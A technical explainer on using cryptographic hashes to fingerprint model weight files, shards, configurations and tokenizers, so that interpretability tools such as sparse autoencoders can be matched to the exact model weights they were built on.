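# Fingerprinting model checkpoints and configurations so that analysis results can be tied to exact weights

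## What a model fingerprint is and why a name is not enough

A model fingerprint is a set of short codes that two people can compare to find out whether they have the same machine-learning model. A program computes each code, or digest, by running a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 over one of the model's files (the weights, the configuration or the tokenizer). Someone who analyzes the model can publish the fingerprint with the result, and a reader who downloads the model later can recompute it to check that it matches. Fingerprints are important in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, because researchers in that field share small tools built to fit the inner activity of one particular model.

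A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a language model's internal activity into more readable pieces. To use somebody else's with SAELens, a software library for training and running sparse autoencoders, a researcher types one name to fetch the autoencoder and another, "gemma-2-2b", to fetch Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. The code runs and produces features because the model outputs vectors of 2,304 numbers, the size the autoencoder accepts. Other weights that produced vectors of that size would also yield features, so she still doesn't know whether these are the weights on which the autoencoder's makers trained it. The library's own example feeds the autoencoder random numbers, with a comment that it works with "any activation tensor of the right shape".

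That flexibility is deliberate, since it lets people use the autoencoders with whatever software they like, but it means the tool is linked to its model by name. SAELens' *Usage Guide* shows how to print an autoencoder's metadata, including the model's name, the place in the model where the autoencoder attaches, and the context size. Neuronpedia is a public site for browsing such features, and its help page *Sparse Autoencoder* gives the identifier format as model, layer, description and author, as in GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB.

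### The parts of a model and the tools that depend on them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of all of them at one point in training. One training run can produce many checkpoints. *Pythia* (2023), a suite of 16 language models for studying how models change as they learn, released 154 checkpoints for each model, or 2,464 in all. The name "Pythia-2.8B" could therefore mean any of 154 different sets of weights unless someone also specifies the checkpoint. Publishers usually split a large checkpoint into several files, called shards, which the software joins on loading.

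The configuration, usually a file named config.json, specifies how the software should compute with the weights, including the number of layers, their width, and the variant of each operation. The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and gives each piece an integer. Since the model receives only the integers, changing the tokenizer can change the model's input for the same sentence, even if the weights stay the same. Users seldom handle these files individually. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that, given only a name, a single call in the company's Transformers library downloads both the weights and the configuration from the Hub, its online repository.

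Most interpretability tools read the residual stream, the vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to at each token position. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, write one step of it as

x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + F_ℓ(x_ℓ)

where x_ℓ is the vector on arrival at block ℓ and F_ℓ is whatever that block computes. Training settles which directions in this vector carry which information. A second run from a different random start may well settle it differently, with vectors of exactly the same length.

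An analysis artifact is anything a researcher fits to, or computes from, a particular model. The most common example here is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which turns a vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc), where σ leaves most entries at zero, and then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = f·W_dec + b_dec. Each row of W_dec is one feature direction. The matrix product requires only that x have the right number of entries, and SAELens' *Training SAEs* places the same condition on the input dimension.

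A tuned lens estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The documentation of Tuned Lens, a library from the research groups FAR and EleutherAI, describes a set of affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), each of which replaces the model's remaining layers. Training reduces the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between each map's prediction and the original model's final output. The finished lens therefore depends on both the activations it reads from the model and the outputs it was trained to match.

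A probe is a simple classifier on activations. For example, elrashid's *gate-phi-4-mini-instruct-l16* estimates whether a prompt is harmful before the model has written anything. It is a logistic regression on the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 16 of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct, so using it correctly requires the right model and the right autoencoder. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the residual stream to push the model's behaviour one way, such as towards refusal. An activation cache is a store of activations on disk. It is perhaps the artifact most easily separated from the record of its source weights, because people can work with a cache for months without loading the model, and they can't tell which weights produced the activations by looking at the numbers.

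### One name, two models

A model's name is not enough to identify its weights, because the weights can change while the name stays the same. In June 2024, Microsoft updated *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct*, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, with additional post-training and released it under the same name in the same repository. The update changed what the model does. On Microsoft's own tests, the score for producing correctly structured JSON rose from 11.5 to 52.3 and the score for XML from 14.4 to 49.8, while MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 68.8 to 70.9. Anyone who wants the earlier version has to request it by its commit hash, which Microsoft provides and which identifies one fixed state of the repository.

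People trained sparse autoencoders on this model around that time. nev's collection *phi-3-4k-saex-test* seems to date from the spring of 2024, before the model was updated. The group coai has two autoencoders on the Hub that it last changed on 18 August 2024, after the update. analist's *Sparse Autoencoders for Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct* gives the model as microsoft/Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, a name that fits both versions. The post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes autoencoders on layers 8 to 28 of "Phi 3 Mini", a label that also covers both the 4K and 128K variants. One can only guess from the dates which autoencoder goes with which weights, because a researcher with an old copy on disk could easily have trained on the spring weights in August. Loading the wrong pair would raise no error, since extra post-training changes the values in the weight matrices but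 not their shapes.

An analyst can't reliably tell from the output that she has loaded the wrong model. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* trained an autoencoder on each of several base models and their chat versions, then swapped the autoencoders within each pair. In several model families up to Mistral-7B, the swapped autoencoder preserved about as much of the model's predictive accuracy as the one trained for it, except on tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text. This is useful for anyone who swaps on purpose, but it also means that an accidental mismatch would often produce sensible-looking features.

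### What a cryptographic hash does

A hash function takes an input of any length and returns an output of fixed length, the digest. For SHA-256 the digest is 256 bits, which people write as 64 hexadecimal digits, whether the input is a configuration of a few hundred bytes or a shard of five gigabytes. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lays down the procedure. The program pads the input and cuts it into blocks M(1) to M(N) of 512 bits each. It starts from a fixed value H(0) and mixes in one block at a time:

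H(i) = C(H(i−1), M(i))

Here C is a fixed scrambling step, and the last value, H(N), is the digest. Each intermediate value feeds the next, so flipping one bit in the first block changes every value after it, and the two digests look no more alike than those of unrelated files. A near match between digests is therefore not evidence that the files are similar. NIST promises a different digest only "with a very high probability", because there are more possible files than digests and some files must share one. Among a billion different files, the chance that any two share a SHA-256 digest by accident is negligible, around 4 in 10^60.

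Two properties of a secure hash function protect against deliberate matches, each against a different attacker. Second-preimage resistance means that, given one particular file, nobody can feasibly find another with the same digest. It protects readers when an honest lab has published a checkpoint and an outsider wants to put a doctored copy on a mirror. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two files with the same digest. The attacker has more freedom here because, as the textbook chapter *Hash Functions and Data Integrity* points out, he can choose both inputs. This property protects against a dishonest publisher, who could otherwise prepare a harmless checkpoint and a harmful one with the same digest, give the harmless one to an auditor, and release the other.

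An attacker who can choose both files needs far fewer attempts to produce a matching pair than one who must match a given file. Among q files there are about q²/2 pairs, and any pair might match, so finding a collision in an n-bit digest takes roughly 2^(n/2) attempts rather than 2^n. NIST's *Hash Functions* accordingly rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of strength against collisions. Its rating against second preimages is 256 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the input. For a five-gigabyte shard, that logarithm is about 26, which leaves 230 bits. Either attack would take far more attempts than any computer could make.

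An older hash function can lose collision resistance while keeping most of its second-preimage resistance. NIST puts SHA-1 below 80 bits against collisions but still near 160 against second preimages, and it deprecated the function in 2011. *Hash functions*, a set of lecture slides by Menezes, puts the collision strength of the still older MD5 at 24 bits after a series of published attacks, which is about 17 million steps and easy for a laptop. An MD5 digest in an old paper still detects a bad download, but it doesn't protect against a publisher who prepared two files with the same digest in order to swap them later.

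If deliberate tampering is ruled out, a 32-bit cyclic redundancy check, the kind used in ZIP files, is enough. It is quick to compute and misses random damage about once in four billion cases. But it is easy to forge because the check is linear in the bits of the file. Someone who has altered a checkpoint can solve a small system of equations to find which of a few dozen low-order weight bits to flip, restoring the old checksum with changes too small to notice. SHA-256 resists this kind of forgery and also catches accidental damage. The person who records a fingerprint seldom knows who will rely on it in five years, so SHA-256 is the sensible default for anything public.

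### Same bytes, same function, same model as in the paper

People who ask whether two models are "the same" may mean that the files contain the same bytes, that the models compute the same function, or that this is the model a certain result was about. A digest alone can be used to check only whether the bytes match.

Different bytes can give the same function. Someone who converts a checkpoint from one file format to another keeps every weight and changes every file digest. The weights themselves can differ too. Suppose a block computes W_out·σ(W_in·x), with σ acting on each hidden unit separately, and P is a matrix that reorders the hidden units. Then

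(W_out·Pᵀ)·σ(P·W_in·x) = W_out·σ(W_in·x)

so shuffling the units consistently leaves the block's output as it was. Thakur and Khoury treat this as a way to launder a checkpoint, that is, to disguise where it came from. For interpretability it has an odd consequence. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream would work as before on the shuffled model, while a probe on the hidden units inside the block would receive its inputs in the wrong order. Even "same function" is too coarse for some artifacts, then, and a mismatched digest is a reason to look closer more than a proof that the result fails.

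The same bytes can also produce different activations, depending on how the software loads them. SAELens includes a warning that the default loading routine in TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, processes the model in a way that may break an autoencoder, even when the files on disk are correct.

A reader can confirm that a model is the one used in a paper only if the paper recorded enough to identify it. Someone who correctly fingerprints today's Phi-3 files may still have nothing to compare the result with. Even records with a field for this information often leave it blank. levmckinney's *Remove broken unembeding hashes* edits 28 tuned-lens records, and the field for the model's revision is empty in 14 of them. Sometimes a record needs to identify more than one model. *Safety Dictionary Top-K* trained each of its autoencoders on an even mixture of activations from a base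 model and its instruction-tuned version, so an adequate record needs two fingerprints. Any record can also be wrong, because the person who made it may have hashed the wrong folder or lied.

### The other meaning of "fingerprint"

In much of the machine-learning literature, "fingerprint" instead means a statistical or behavioural mark that shows where a model came from. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) surveys methods that use such marks to prove ownership. Some researchers look for the marks in the model's weights or internal activity, as in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026). Others plant a private pattern of expression in the model before release and test for it later, as in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026).

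Fingerprints for proving ownership and fingerprints for identifying exact weights have nearly opposite requirements. An owner who suspects theft wants a mark that survives fine-tuning, compression and disguise, so Thakur and Khoury consider the key limitation of cryptographic hashes to be that they no longer match after any change to the weights. That sensitivity is why a hash is useful to someone who wants to tie an autoencoder to its model. Thakur and Khoury's lineage score is near 1 for a model and its fine-tuned descendant, which correctly indicates shared ancestry but doesn't help a researcher determine which of the two she has loaded.

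Statistical marks also have error rates. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports identifying 165 models behind a commercial service from the distribution of their single-token answers to short queries. The equal error rate, the point at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent, was 7.3%. That would be far too high for telling apart two neighbouring checkpoints of one training run. But a customer who reaches a model only through a company's interface has no files to hash, so a behavioural test may be the best evidence she can get.

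## Hashing the weight files

Anyone who has the weight files can fingerprint them by running a standard program such as sha256sum on each one. This takes one command, and the user doesn't need to know what is inside the file. But some bytes in a weight file have no effect on the model, so even two files in the same format can hold the same weights and have different digests. The user needs to know the file's layout to tell this harmless difference from a change in the weights.

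### The layout of a safetensors file

Many open models come as safetensors files. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as one weight matrix, and a model may have hundreds of them. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the file has three parts, in this order:

1. Eight bytes that give the length N of the header, as an unsigned integer with the least significant byte first (little-endian).
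2. N bytes of header, which is JSON text. Each tensor has an entry with its name, its number format (dtype), its shape, and a pair of data_offsets that mark where its bytes begin and end. An optional entry named `__metadata__` can hold free text.
3. The raw bytes of the tensors, up to the end of the file.

In GPT-2's file, for example, the entry for a small tensor called h.10.ln_1.weight gives the dtype F32 (32-bit floating point), the shape [768], and the offsets 223154176 and 223157248. The offsets are 3,072 bytes apart, which is the size of 768 four-byte numbers. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows how to fetch this header with two small web requests, one for the first eight bytes and one for the next N, so you can check names and shapes without downloading half a gigabyte of weights. But the header contains no digest of the data, and two checkpoints from one training run can have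 identical headers, so a matching header is no evidence that the weights match.

The offsets are relative to the start of the data, not the start of the file. mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* (2024) explains that offsets from the start of the file would be circular, because they would depend on the header's length, which itself depends on the offsets written in the header. A program can therefore lengthen the header without changing any offset, although it has to rewrite the whole file to do so.

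The format also fixes the byte order within each number and stores matrices row by row, so the same tensor in the same dtype gives the same bytes on any machine. Comparing bytes is slightly stricter than comparing numbers. For instance, 0.0 and −0.0 are equal in arithmetic but have different bytes.

An earlier version of the safetensors library accepted leftover bytes at the end of a file. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that one could append arbitrary data to a valid file, and so build a file that was valid both as safetensors and as another format, such as ZIP. Two programs could then have read different contents from the same bytes, and a file digest would not have revealed the difference. The library's current code, shown in docs.rs' *tensor.rs* for version 0.7.0, requires each tensor to begin where the previous one ends and the last one to finish at the end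 of the file. The format also forbids two header entries with the same name, but Hugging Face warns that some parsers may not enforce this, so a careful hashing program should check for duplicates itself.

### Two files with the same weights

The smallest useful example is a file with one F32 tensor, "a", that holds the numbers 1.0 and 2.0. Without any spaces, its header is

`{"a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}`

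which is 54 bytes long. With eight bytes before it and eight bytes of data after it, the file comes to 70 bytes. The format lets a program pad the header with spaces at the end. Two spaces bring the header to 56 bytes and the file to 72.

| Part | Compact file | Padded file |
|---|---|---|
| Header length | 36 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | 38 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 |
| Header | 54 characters | the same 54 characters and two spaces |
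| Data | 00 00 80 3F 00 00 00 40 | 00 00 80 3F 00 00 00 40 |
| Total | 70 bytes | 72 bytes |

The two files differ from the first byte, which is hexadecimal 36 (54) in one and 38 (56) in the other, so their SHA-256 digests are unrelated. But the eight bytes of data are the same, and any program that follows the format will load the same two numbers from either file.

This happens with real models too. In *model.safetensors file's tensors are all odd aligned causing performance issues*, the Hub user iankronquist posted the opening bytes of a 3.55-gigabyte model file with a 38,613-byte header. The odd length put every tensor at an odd position, which can slow down programs that map the file into memory. iankronquist suggested padding the header with spaces. Version 0.7.0 of the library pads every header to a multiple of eight bytes, so it would write the 72-byte version of the small example.

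The same version sorts the tensors by dtype and then by name. In iankronquist's file, model.embed_tokens.weight comes first and lm_head.weight comes last, which isn't alphabetical. Loading that file and saving it again would reorder the tensors and change the digest, even if no weights changed.

Running the same export script twice may produce different files. The code on docs.rs stores the optional metadata in a Rust HashMap, whose order can vary between runs. If there are two or more metadata entries, they can appear in the header in a different order each time.

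### Shards and the index file

The language model BLOOM has 176 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, about 352 gigabytes in total, so its publisher splits it into shards. Each shard is a complete safetensors file with its own header. Publishers also include an index file, usually called model.safetensors.index.json, whose weight_map lists each tensor's name and the shard that contains it.

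Weights are divided into shards mostly for convenience. *Source code for onnx_safetensors._safetensors_io* adds tensors to a shard in their current order and starts a new shard when the next tensor would push the current one over a maximum size. With six tensors of two gigabytes each, a limit of five gigabytes gives three shards of two tensors, and a limit of seven gives two shards of three. No shard in one set has the same digest as any shard in the other, and the index also differs, even though all the weights are the same.

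A list of shard digests should include the index's digest, because software uses the index to find each tensor. If a folder contains an old and a new shard that both have a tensor called "a", the index determines which copy the program loads. A program that hashes the tensors can instead check that every name occurs in exactly one shard and that the index maps it to that shard.

### One digest per file or one per tensor

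Anyone can compute a file digest with ordinary tools, whatever the file's format. This matters most for older PyTorch checkpoints in Python's pickle format, which can run arbitrary code when loaded. Loading such a file just to inspect its tensors is unsafe, so it helps to be able to hash it first and compare the digest with a trusted one. A file digest also covers bytes that a parser would skip.

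A tensor digest covers a single tensor's name, dtype, shape and data. Padding, metadata and sharding don't affect it. When two models differ, a list of tensor digests also shows where. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which describes a system for checking models as they load onto a graphics processor (GPU), offers a digest per layer for cases such as fine-tuning, where a developer changes some layers and freezes the rest. A list of tensor digests would also help a researcher using a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 12. The activations there depend only on the embeddings and the blocks up to that point. If two models differ only in later blocks, an autoencoder trained on one gets the same input from the other, though her conclusions about the model's final output may not carry over.

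*Pin and Replay, or Refuse* (2026) gives an idea of how much recomputation finer digests can avoid. It describes a tool that updates old annotations when a new version of Pfam, a database of protein families, is released. The tool hashes each entry separately, leaving out lines for build dates, build commands and comments. Between releases 38.1 and 38.2, 86.6% of the entries kept their digests. A digest of the whole database changes with any edit, so a cache that depended on it would have had to redo everything. Someone still has to decide what to leave out of each hash. The tool includes names, so it counts a renamed family as changed even if its model is the same, and people who hash tensors also have to decide whether to include names.

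A working example for language models is gguf-hash, a tool that comes with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Its GGUF format keeps the tensors and metadata in one file. The tool's README, *llama-gguf-hash*, explains that sha256sum is not ideal for checking the tensor data after someone edits the metadata. So gguf-hash prints a digest for each tensor's bytes and another for the whole model. A user can save the output as a manifest and check a file against it later.

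The llama-gguf-hash tool defaults to xxh64, a fast 64-bit hash that gives no protection against deliberate forgery, so anyone who wants to publish a SHA-256 digest has to request it with an option listed in Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (2026). The code in Debian's *gguf-hash.cpp* computes the whole-model digest over the tensors' raw bytes in file order, without their names, shapes or types. Swapping the names of two equally large matrices while leaving their bytes in place would therefore change what the model computes but not the whole-model digest. The per-tensor lines would reveal the swap, because each has the tensor's name beside its digest.

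Those lines also include the file's name as the user typed it, so checking a renamed copy reports "Not Found" instead of a match. A match covers only the weights, not the configuration and tokenizer that GGUF metadata usually includes. Another script, gguf-checksum in Ecosyste.ms' *GGUF Tools*, sorts the fields before hashing, so their order in the file doesn't affect the result. Its overall digest differs from sha256sum's, even when both use SHA-256 on the same file.

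### A root digest that doesn't depend on sharding

A list of several hundred tensor digests is useful for finding a difference, but a paper needs something shorter. A root digest combines the list into one code. The following recipe gives the same root however the publisher divides the files:

1. Read the header of every shard and list the tensors. Stop if a name occurs twice or if the index disagrees with the shards.
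2. For each tensor, compute d = SHA-256(E(name) ‖ E(dtype) ‖ E(shape) ‖ E(data)). Here ‖ means joining end to end, and E(x) is the length of x as an eight-byte integer, followed by x itself. Write the shape as a series of eight-byte integers.
3. Sort the tensors by name, comparing the names byte by byte.
4. Compute R = SHA-256(T ‖ d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ … ‖ dₙ), where T is a fixed label for this recipe.

The calculation doesn't use shard names or offsets. For the tensor "a" above, the 70-byte file and the 72-byte file give the same 52-byte input to step 2. The sorting rule must be specified exactly, because a plain comparison of bytes puts "layers.10" before "layers.2", and a program that sorts the layers by number would get a different root.

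Without the lengths in step 2, two different models can produce the same input to the hash function, and their digests will then match no matter how strong the function is. Suppose a program just joined the raw bytes of all the tensors. A model with the values 1.0 and 2.0 in tensor "a" could give the same eight bytes as a model with 1.0 in "a" and 2.0 in "b". Those bytes would also be the integers 1,065,353,216 and 1,073,741,824 if the header gave the dtype as I32, which is why the dtype belongs in the hash. Writing the shape as digits with no separator doesn't work either, since a 1 × 11 matrix and an 11 × 1 matrix both become "111". A text manifest with one line per tensor can also be ambiguous, because a JSON name can include a line break and so look like two entries.

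A JSON manifest needs a fixed serialization before hashing, because the same content can be written with different spacing, key order and number formats. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for tracking the documents that AI agents consult, uses RFC 8785, a standard that defines a single serialization. With an improvised rule, programs written in different languages could handle numbers or Unicode characters differently and get different digests from the same data.

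A Merkle tree is another way to reduce many digests to one. The program hashes each block of data separately and then hashes neighbouring digests in pairs:

parent = h(left ‖ right)

In a hash tree, the program hashes digests together in pairs until one digest, the root, is left. If one block changes, the program only has to recompute the digests on the path from that block to the root. A publisher can show that a tensor belongs to a root by supplying one neighbouring digest per level. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 581 tensors, so this would take ten digests, or 320 bytes. The full list of 581 digests is still under 19 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with gigabytes of weights. A sorted list of digests is simpler for publishing a fingerprint, while the tree is more useful for speed, because many processors can hash different blocks at the same time.

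A published Merkle root needs a description of how the tree was built, preferably with code, so that someone else can recompute it. Gan and Ghodsi build their tree on blocks of 8,192 bytes. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system for checking training that a client has delegated to others, builds its tree on the individual operations of a training step, with the hashes of their input and output tensors. The two methods would give unrelated roots for the same weights, and neither root would match the output of sha256sum.

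### Which changes matter

The table compares common changes to a checkpoint. It assumes that the tensor digests cover name, dtype, shape and data, and that the root covers only the model's weights.

| Change | Values of the weights | File digests | Tensor digests | Root digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata or header padding | same | change | same | same |
| Order of tensors in the file | same | change | same | same |
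| Division into shards | same | change | same | same |
| Removal of optimizer state | same | change | same | same |
| New name for a tensor | same | change | change for that tensor | changes |
| Conversion from F32 to BF16 | mostly rounded | change | change | changes |
| Quantization | altered | change | change for the quantized tensors | changes |
| Merging an adapter | altered | change | change for the tensors it adjusts | changes |

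Converting weights to another number format changes all the digests, even when it preserves every value. BF16 is a 16-bit format that keeps the first half of a 32-bit number's bits, after rounding. Converting from F32 to BF16 preserves 1.0 and 2.0 exactly, as the four bytes 80 3F 00 40, but changes 0.1 to about 0.1001. Converting from BF16 to F32 loses nothing because it only adds zeros. A researcher who suspects that this conversion caused a digest mismatch can convert the BF16 copy to F32 and hash the result.

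Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, often four or eight, and the original values can't be recovered. An adapter is a small set of extra matrices trained during fine-tuning. In the common LoRA method, merging the adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + s·B·A, where B and A are thin matrices and s is a scaling factor. Subtracting s·B·A later usually won't restore the original digest, because the arithmetic rounds the weights slightly.

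The root digest can also differ between two copies of a model that compute the same function. Some models use one matrix both to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens, and some export programs write this matrix once while others write it twice. The resulting files have different lists of tensors and therefore different root digests. Converting a model from safetensors to GGUF also changes the root digest because the conversion renames the tensors.

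In *PDE-OBS*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark for neural networks that reconstruct and forecast physical fields such as heat or fluid flow, with 441 trained models. Their evaluation records tie each result to the digest of the checkpoint that produced it. Before publishing the checkpoints, however, they removed the states of the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training) and the random number generator, along with metadata that could identify people. This changed the files but not the parameters, so a reader who hashed a downloaded checkpoint would not have found its digest in the evaluation records.

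The release therefore includes manifests that map each original digest to the digest of the stripped file, with a warning that the two are not interchangeable. On 26 September 2026 the team republished the data and models from de-identified copies and added mappings for the files that had changed. Xu and colleagues report that 6,477 files in the model deposit match their declared digests, using SHA-256 for large files and Git's own file identifiers for the others. They treat downloading everything and reproducing the predictions as a separate test, which they do not report as complete.

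The mapping solves the practical problem, but a reader who has only the stripped file must trust the publisher's claim that the original held the same parameters. If the evaluation records had also included a root digest over the parameters, it would have matched before and after the stripping, and readers could have compared the weights without a mapping. Anyone who wants to resume a training run exactly still needs the original files for their optimizer state because, as Xu and colleagues note, a file with only the weights can't restore the full state of training.

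### How long hashing takes

Hashing takes little time for most researchers. Arun and colleagues timed the hashing of complete training states on a machine with an Apple M3 chip and 128 gigabytes of memory. Hashing took under a second for DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, around 2.5 seconds for Llama-1B, and around 15 seconds for Llama-8B. These figures include the state of the Adam optimizer, which is twice as large as the weights. At four bytes per number, the Llama-8B state is about 96 gigabytes, so the machine hashed more than six gigabytes a second. The weights of an 8B model at two bytes each are 16 gigabytes and would take under three seconds at that rate.

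A rate that high probably requires several processor cores, so sha256sum, which uses only one, may take several times as long. Reading the files from disk could well be slower than either. Still, somebody who has spent twenty minutes downloading a model has little reason to skip the hash. The added time becomes noticeable when a program checks a model on every load, or when training software hashes the state after every step, which Arun and colleagues think takes too much computation for large models.

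Gan and Ghodsi moved the work to the GPU for this reason. On a processor with 64 cores, GPT2-XL took up to 26 seconds to hash, depending on the hash function. A GPU has thousands of threads, but the usual form of SHA-256 can't make use of them, since each step needs the result of the one before. Sentry instead gives each thread one block of 8,192 bytes and combines the results in a Merkle tree. The difficulty is that the tensors lie scattered around the GPU's memory, and Gan and Ghodsi compare three ways of dealing with that:

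- Coalesced hashing copies all the tensors into one continuous stretch of memory and builds a single tree over it. For GPT2-XL the copy needs an extra 8,623 megabytes, as much as the model itself.
- Per-layer hashing builds a tree for each tensor and then combines the tensor roots. It needs only 54 extra megabytes for GPT2-XL and yields a digest for every tensor, but it slows down on models with many small tensors, such as the image classifier ResNet152, which has 932.
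- In-place hashing gives the threads a table of memory addresses so that they can read every tensor where it lies. It also needs 54 megabytes and was usually the fastest.

In-place hashing on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU, with the highest figure for SHA-3. The GPU has less of an advantage for SHA-256 because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. For SHA-256, the GPU was between 1.1 and 30 times as fast across the three methods and five models, and up to 52 times as fast for GPT2-XL on the larger A100. Four types of GPU produced identical digests.

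Sentry also includes a lattice hash, which adds up the digests of the blocks instead of arranging them in a tree:

L = h(M₁) + h(M₂) + … + h(M_k) mod q

Here M₁ to M_k are the blocks, and each is hashed with its position because the sum would otherwise be the same whatever order the blocks were in. To update L after a change to one block, a program subtracts the old digest and adds the new one. The program can also add the digests of small tensors as soon as they are ready, without waiting for large ones. This made the per-layer version 5% to 41% faster.

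Sentry's published algorithms hash only the tensors' bytes, without names or shapes, so they share the weakness of gguf-hash's whole-model digest. They also hash the weights in memory. If the loading software has converted the weights from F32 to BF16, the digest will cover the converted weights and won't match one computed from the tensors on disk, even with the same hashing method.

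## Hashing the configuration and tokenizer

Two researchers with identical weights can still run different models if their configurations or tokenizers differ, so a fingerprint also needs digests of the configuration and tokenizer. These files are small and quick to hash, but publishers edit them far more often than they edit weights, and many of the edits don't affect the model.

### Settings that change the function

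If a configuration gives the wrong width, the tensors don't fit and the software normally stops with an error. The settings below don't affect the shape of any tensor, so the model loads without an error even when they are wrong.

| Setting | Usual field | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization constant | rms_norm_eps | how far the model scales up small activations |
| Activation function | hidden_act or hidden_activation | the curve that each hidden unit's value passes through |
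| Position encoding | rope_theta | how quickly the encoding changes from one token to the next |
| Attention scale | query_pre_attn_scalar | how strongly attention favours the best-matching tokens |
| Attention window | sliding_window | how far back a token can attend |
| Weight tying | tie_word_embeddings | whether the embedding matrix also scores the next token |

Some wrong values do harm only under certain conditions. Many models mark position with rotary embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in the attention vectors by an angle that grows with the token's position. For pair i in a vector of d numbers, the rotation per token is

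angle = rope_theta^(−2i/d)

Halfway along the vector, the rotation per position is 0.01 radians if rope_theta is 10,000 and 0.001 radians if it is 1,000,000. Between two tokens 100 positions apart, the rotation is 1 radian or 0.1 radians, so a wrong value mostly affects tokens that are far apart. A wrong attention window has no effect on texts shorter than the window. AI Engineer (2024), in notes on a talk by Daniel Han of the software company Unsloth, mentions a correction to Phi-3's window from 2,047 tokens to 2,048, which would not change an analysis of 1,000-token texts.

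Weight tying affects only the end of the computation. Llama 2's configuration sets it to false. Changing this to true would make the software score the next token with the embedding matrix instead of the separate output matrix. The predictions would be useless, but the residual stream would be unchanged.

Another field, model_type, selects the code that runs the model, and different code can use the same stored number differently. According to the documentation of vLLM, a program for serving language models, Gemma's normalization multiplies by 1 + w, where w is the stored weight, while the ordinary version multiplies by w.

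### Corrections that publishers made after release

The Hugging Face version of Meta's Llama 2 had the wrong normalization constant, or epsilon. The commit list in Protect AI's *meta-llama / Llama-2-7b-chat-hf* includes an "Update for rms_norm_eps" without the values, but they appear in copies of the configuration. One copy on Hugging Face, which lists Meta's repository as its source, has 1e-06. Another, hdnh2006's *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf / config.json*, has 1e-05, the default in PyTorch's *llama2*. Meta's correction therefore seems to have raised epsilon from 1e-06 to 1e-05. Both copies have the same library version, 4.32.0.dev0, so that field couldn't be used to tell which epsilon a copy had.

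Other people's models had already inherited the error. In *RMSNorm eps value is wrong*, qnixsynapse asked the publisher of one such model to upload a new configuration because the one in the official repository had since been fixed. The official commit history doesn't help much in dating a copy, since four of its other commits have only the message "Update config.json".

In the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the error was in the attention scale. Attention compares a query vector q from one token with a key vector k from another, using the score

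score = q·k / √s

Google's configuration set s to 224, which is the model's width divided by its number of attention heads. danielhanchen proposed 256 in *9B*, and a maintainer merged the change. The old value made every score about 7% too large, since √(256/224) is 1.069. If one token's score should have exceeded another's by 2, it exceeded it by 2.14 instead, and the ratio between their attention weights rose from 7.4 to about 8.5.

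That correction also took time to spread. AlexHung29629, in *query_pre_attn_scalar = 224?*, questioned a converted copy that still had the old value, and Dampfinchen, in *Fix query_pre_attn_scalar value*, submitted the fix for a fine-tuned descendant. Gerganov and Han (2024), in *llama : fix Gemma-2 Query scaling factors*, made the matching change to llama.cpp on 14 July. Their patch removes five lines from the conversion script and puts all the new code in the program. The same GGUF file could therefore produce different attention scores before and after an update of llama.cpp, even though its digest would stay the same.

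The first Gemma models had a problem with the activation function. Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Fixing All Gemma Bugs*, listed eight problems they had found in Gemma and the software that ran it. One was that the software used the exact GELU function, where the model needed an approximation to it:

- exact: x·Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution
- approximate: ½x·(1 + tanh(√(2/π)·(x + 0.044715x³)))

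The exact function and the approximation never differ by more than about 0.0005. At x = 2.7, the exact function gives 2.6906 and the approximation gives 2.6911. AI Engineer rightly notes that the exact function is still wrong for weights trained with the approximation. But the difference is smaller than the rounding error of the BF16 number format at that value, so this correction probably changed little by itself.

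Sometimes nobody has established which value is right. jrc (2024), in *Update `rope_theta` to correct value*, proposed a one-line change to the configuration of CodeLlama-70b-Python. jrc, in *[BUG] Incorrect `rope_theta`*, gives the reason for a model in this family, which is that its value is 10,000 while the other CodeLlama configurations have 1,000,000. The difference suggests an error, but a developer can train one member of a family differently. msdejong, in *What is the correct norm eps for 14B and 32B base models?*, noticed a similar inconsistency in Qwen2.5, where the two base models have an epsilon of 1e-5 and their instruction-tuned versions have 1e-6. A digest identifies the value an analyst used but doesn't show whether the model was trained with it, which only the developer can confirm.

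### How much a wrong epsilon matters

Llama 2 normalizes the residual stream before each attention and feed-forward step. The calculation, leaving out the learned weight that vLLM includes in its formula, is

y = x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Epsilon keeps the denominator away from zero. If the mean square of x is m, raising epsilon from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ multiplies every entry of y by √((m + 10⁻⁶)/(m + 10⁻⁵)). When m is 10⁻⁵, this factor is about 0.742, so the output shrinks by about 26%.

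| mean(x²) | Reduction in y |
|---|---|
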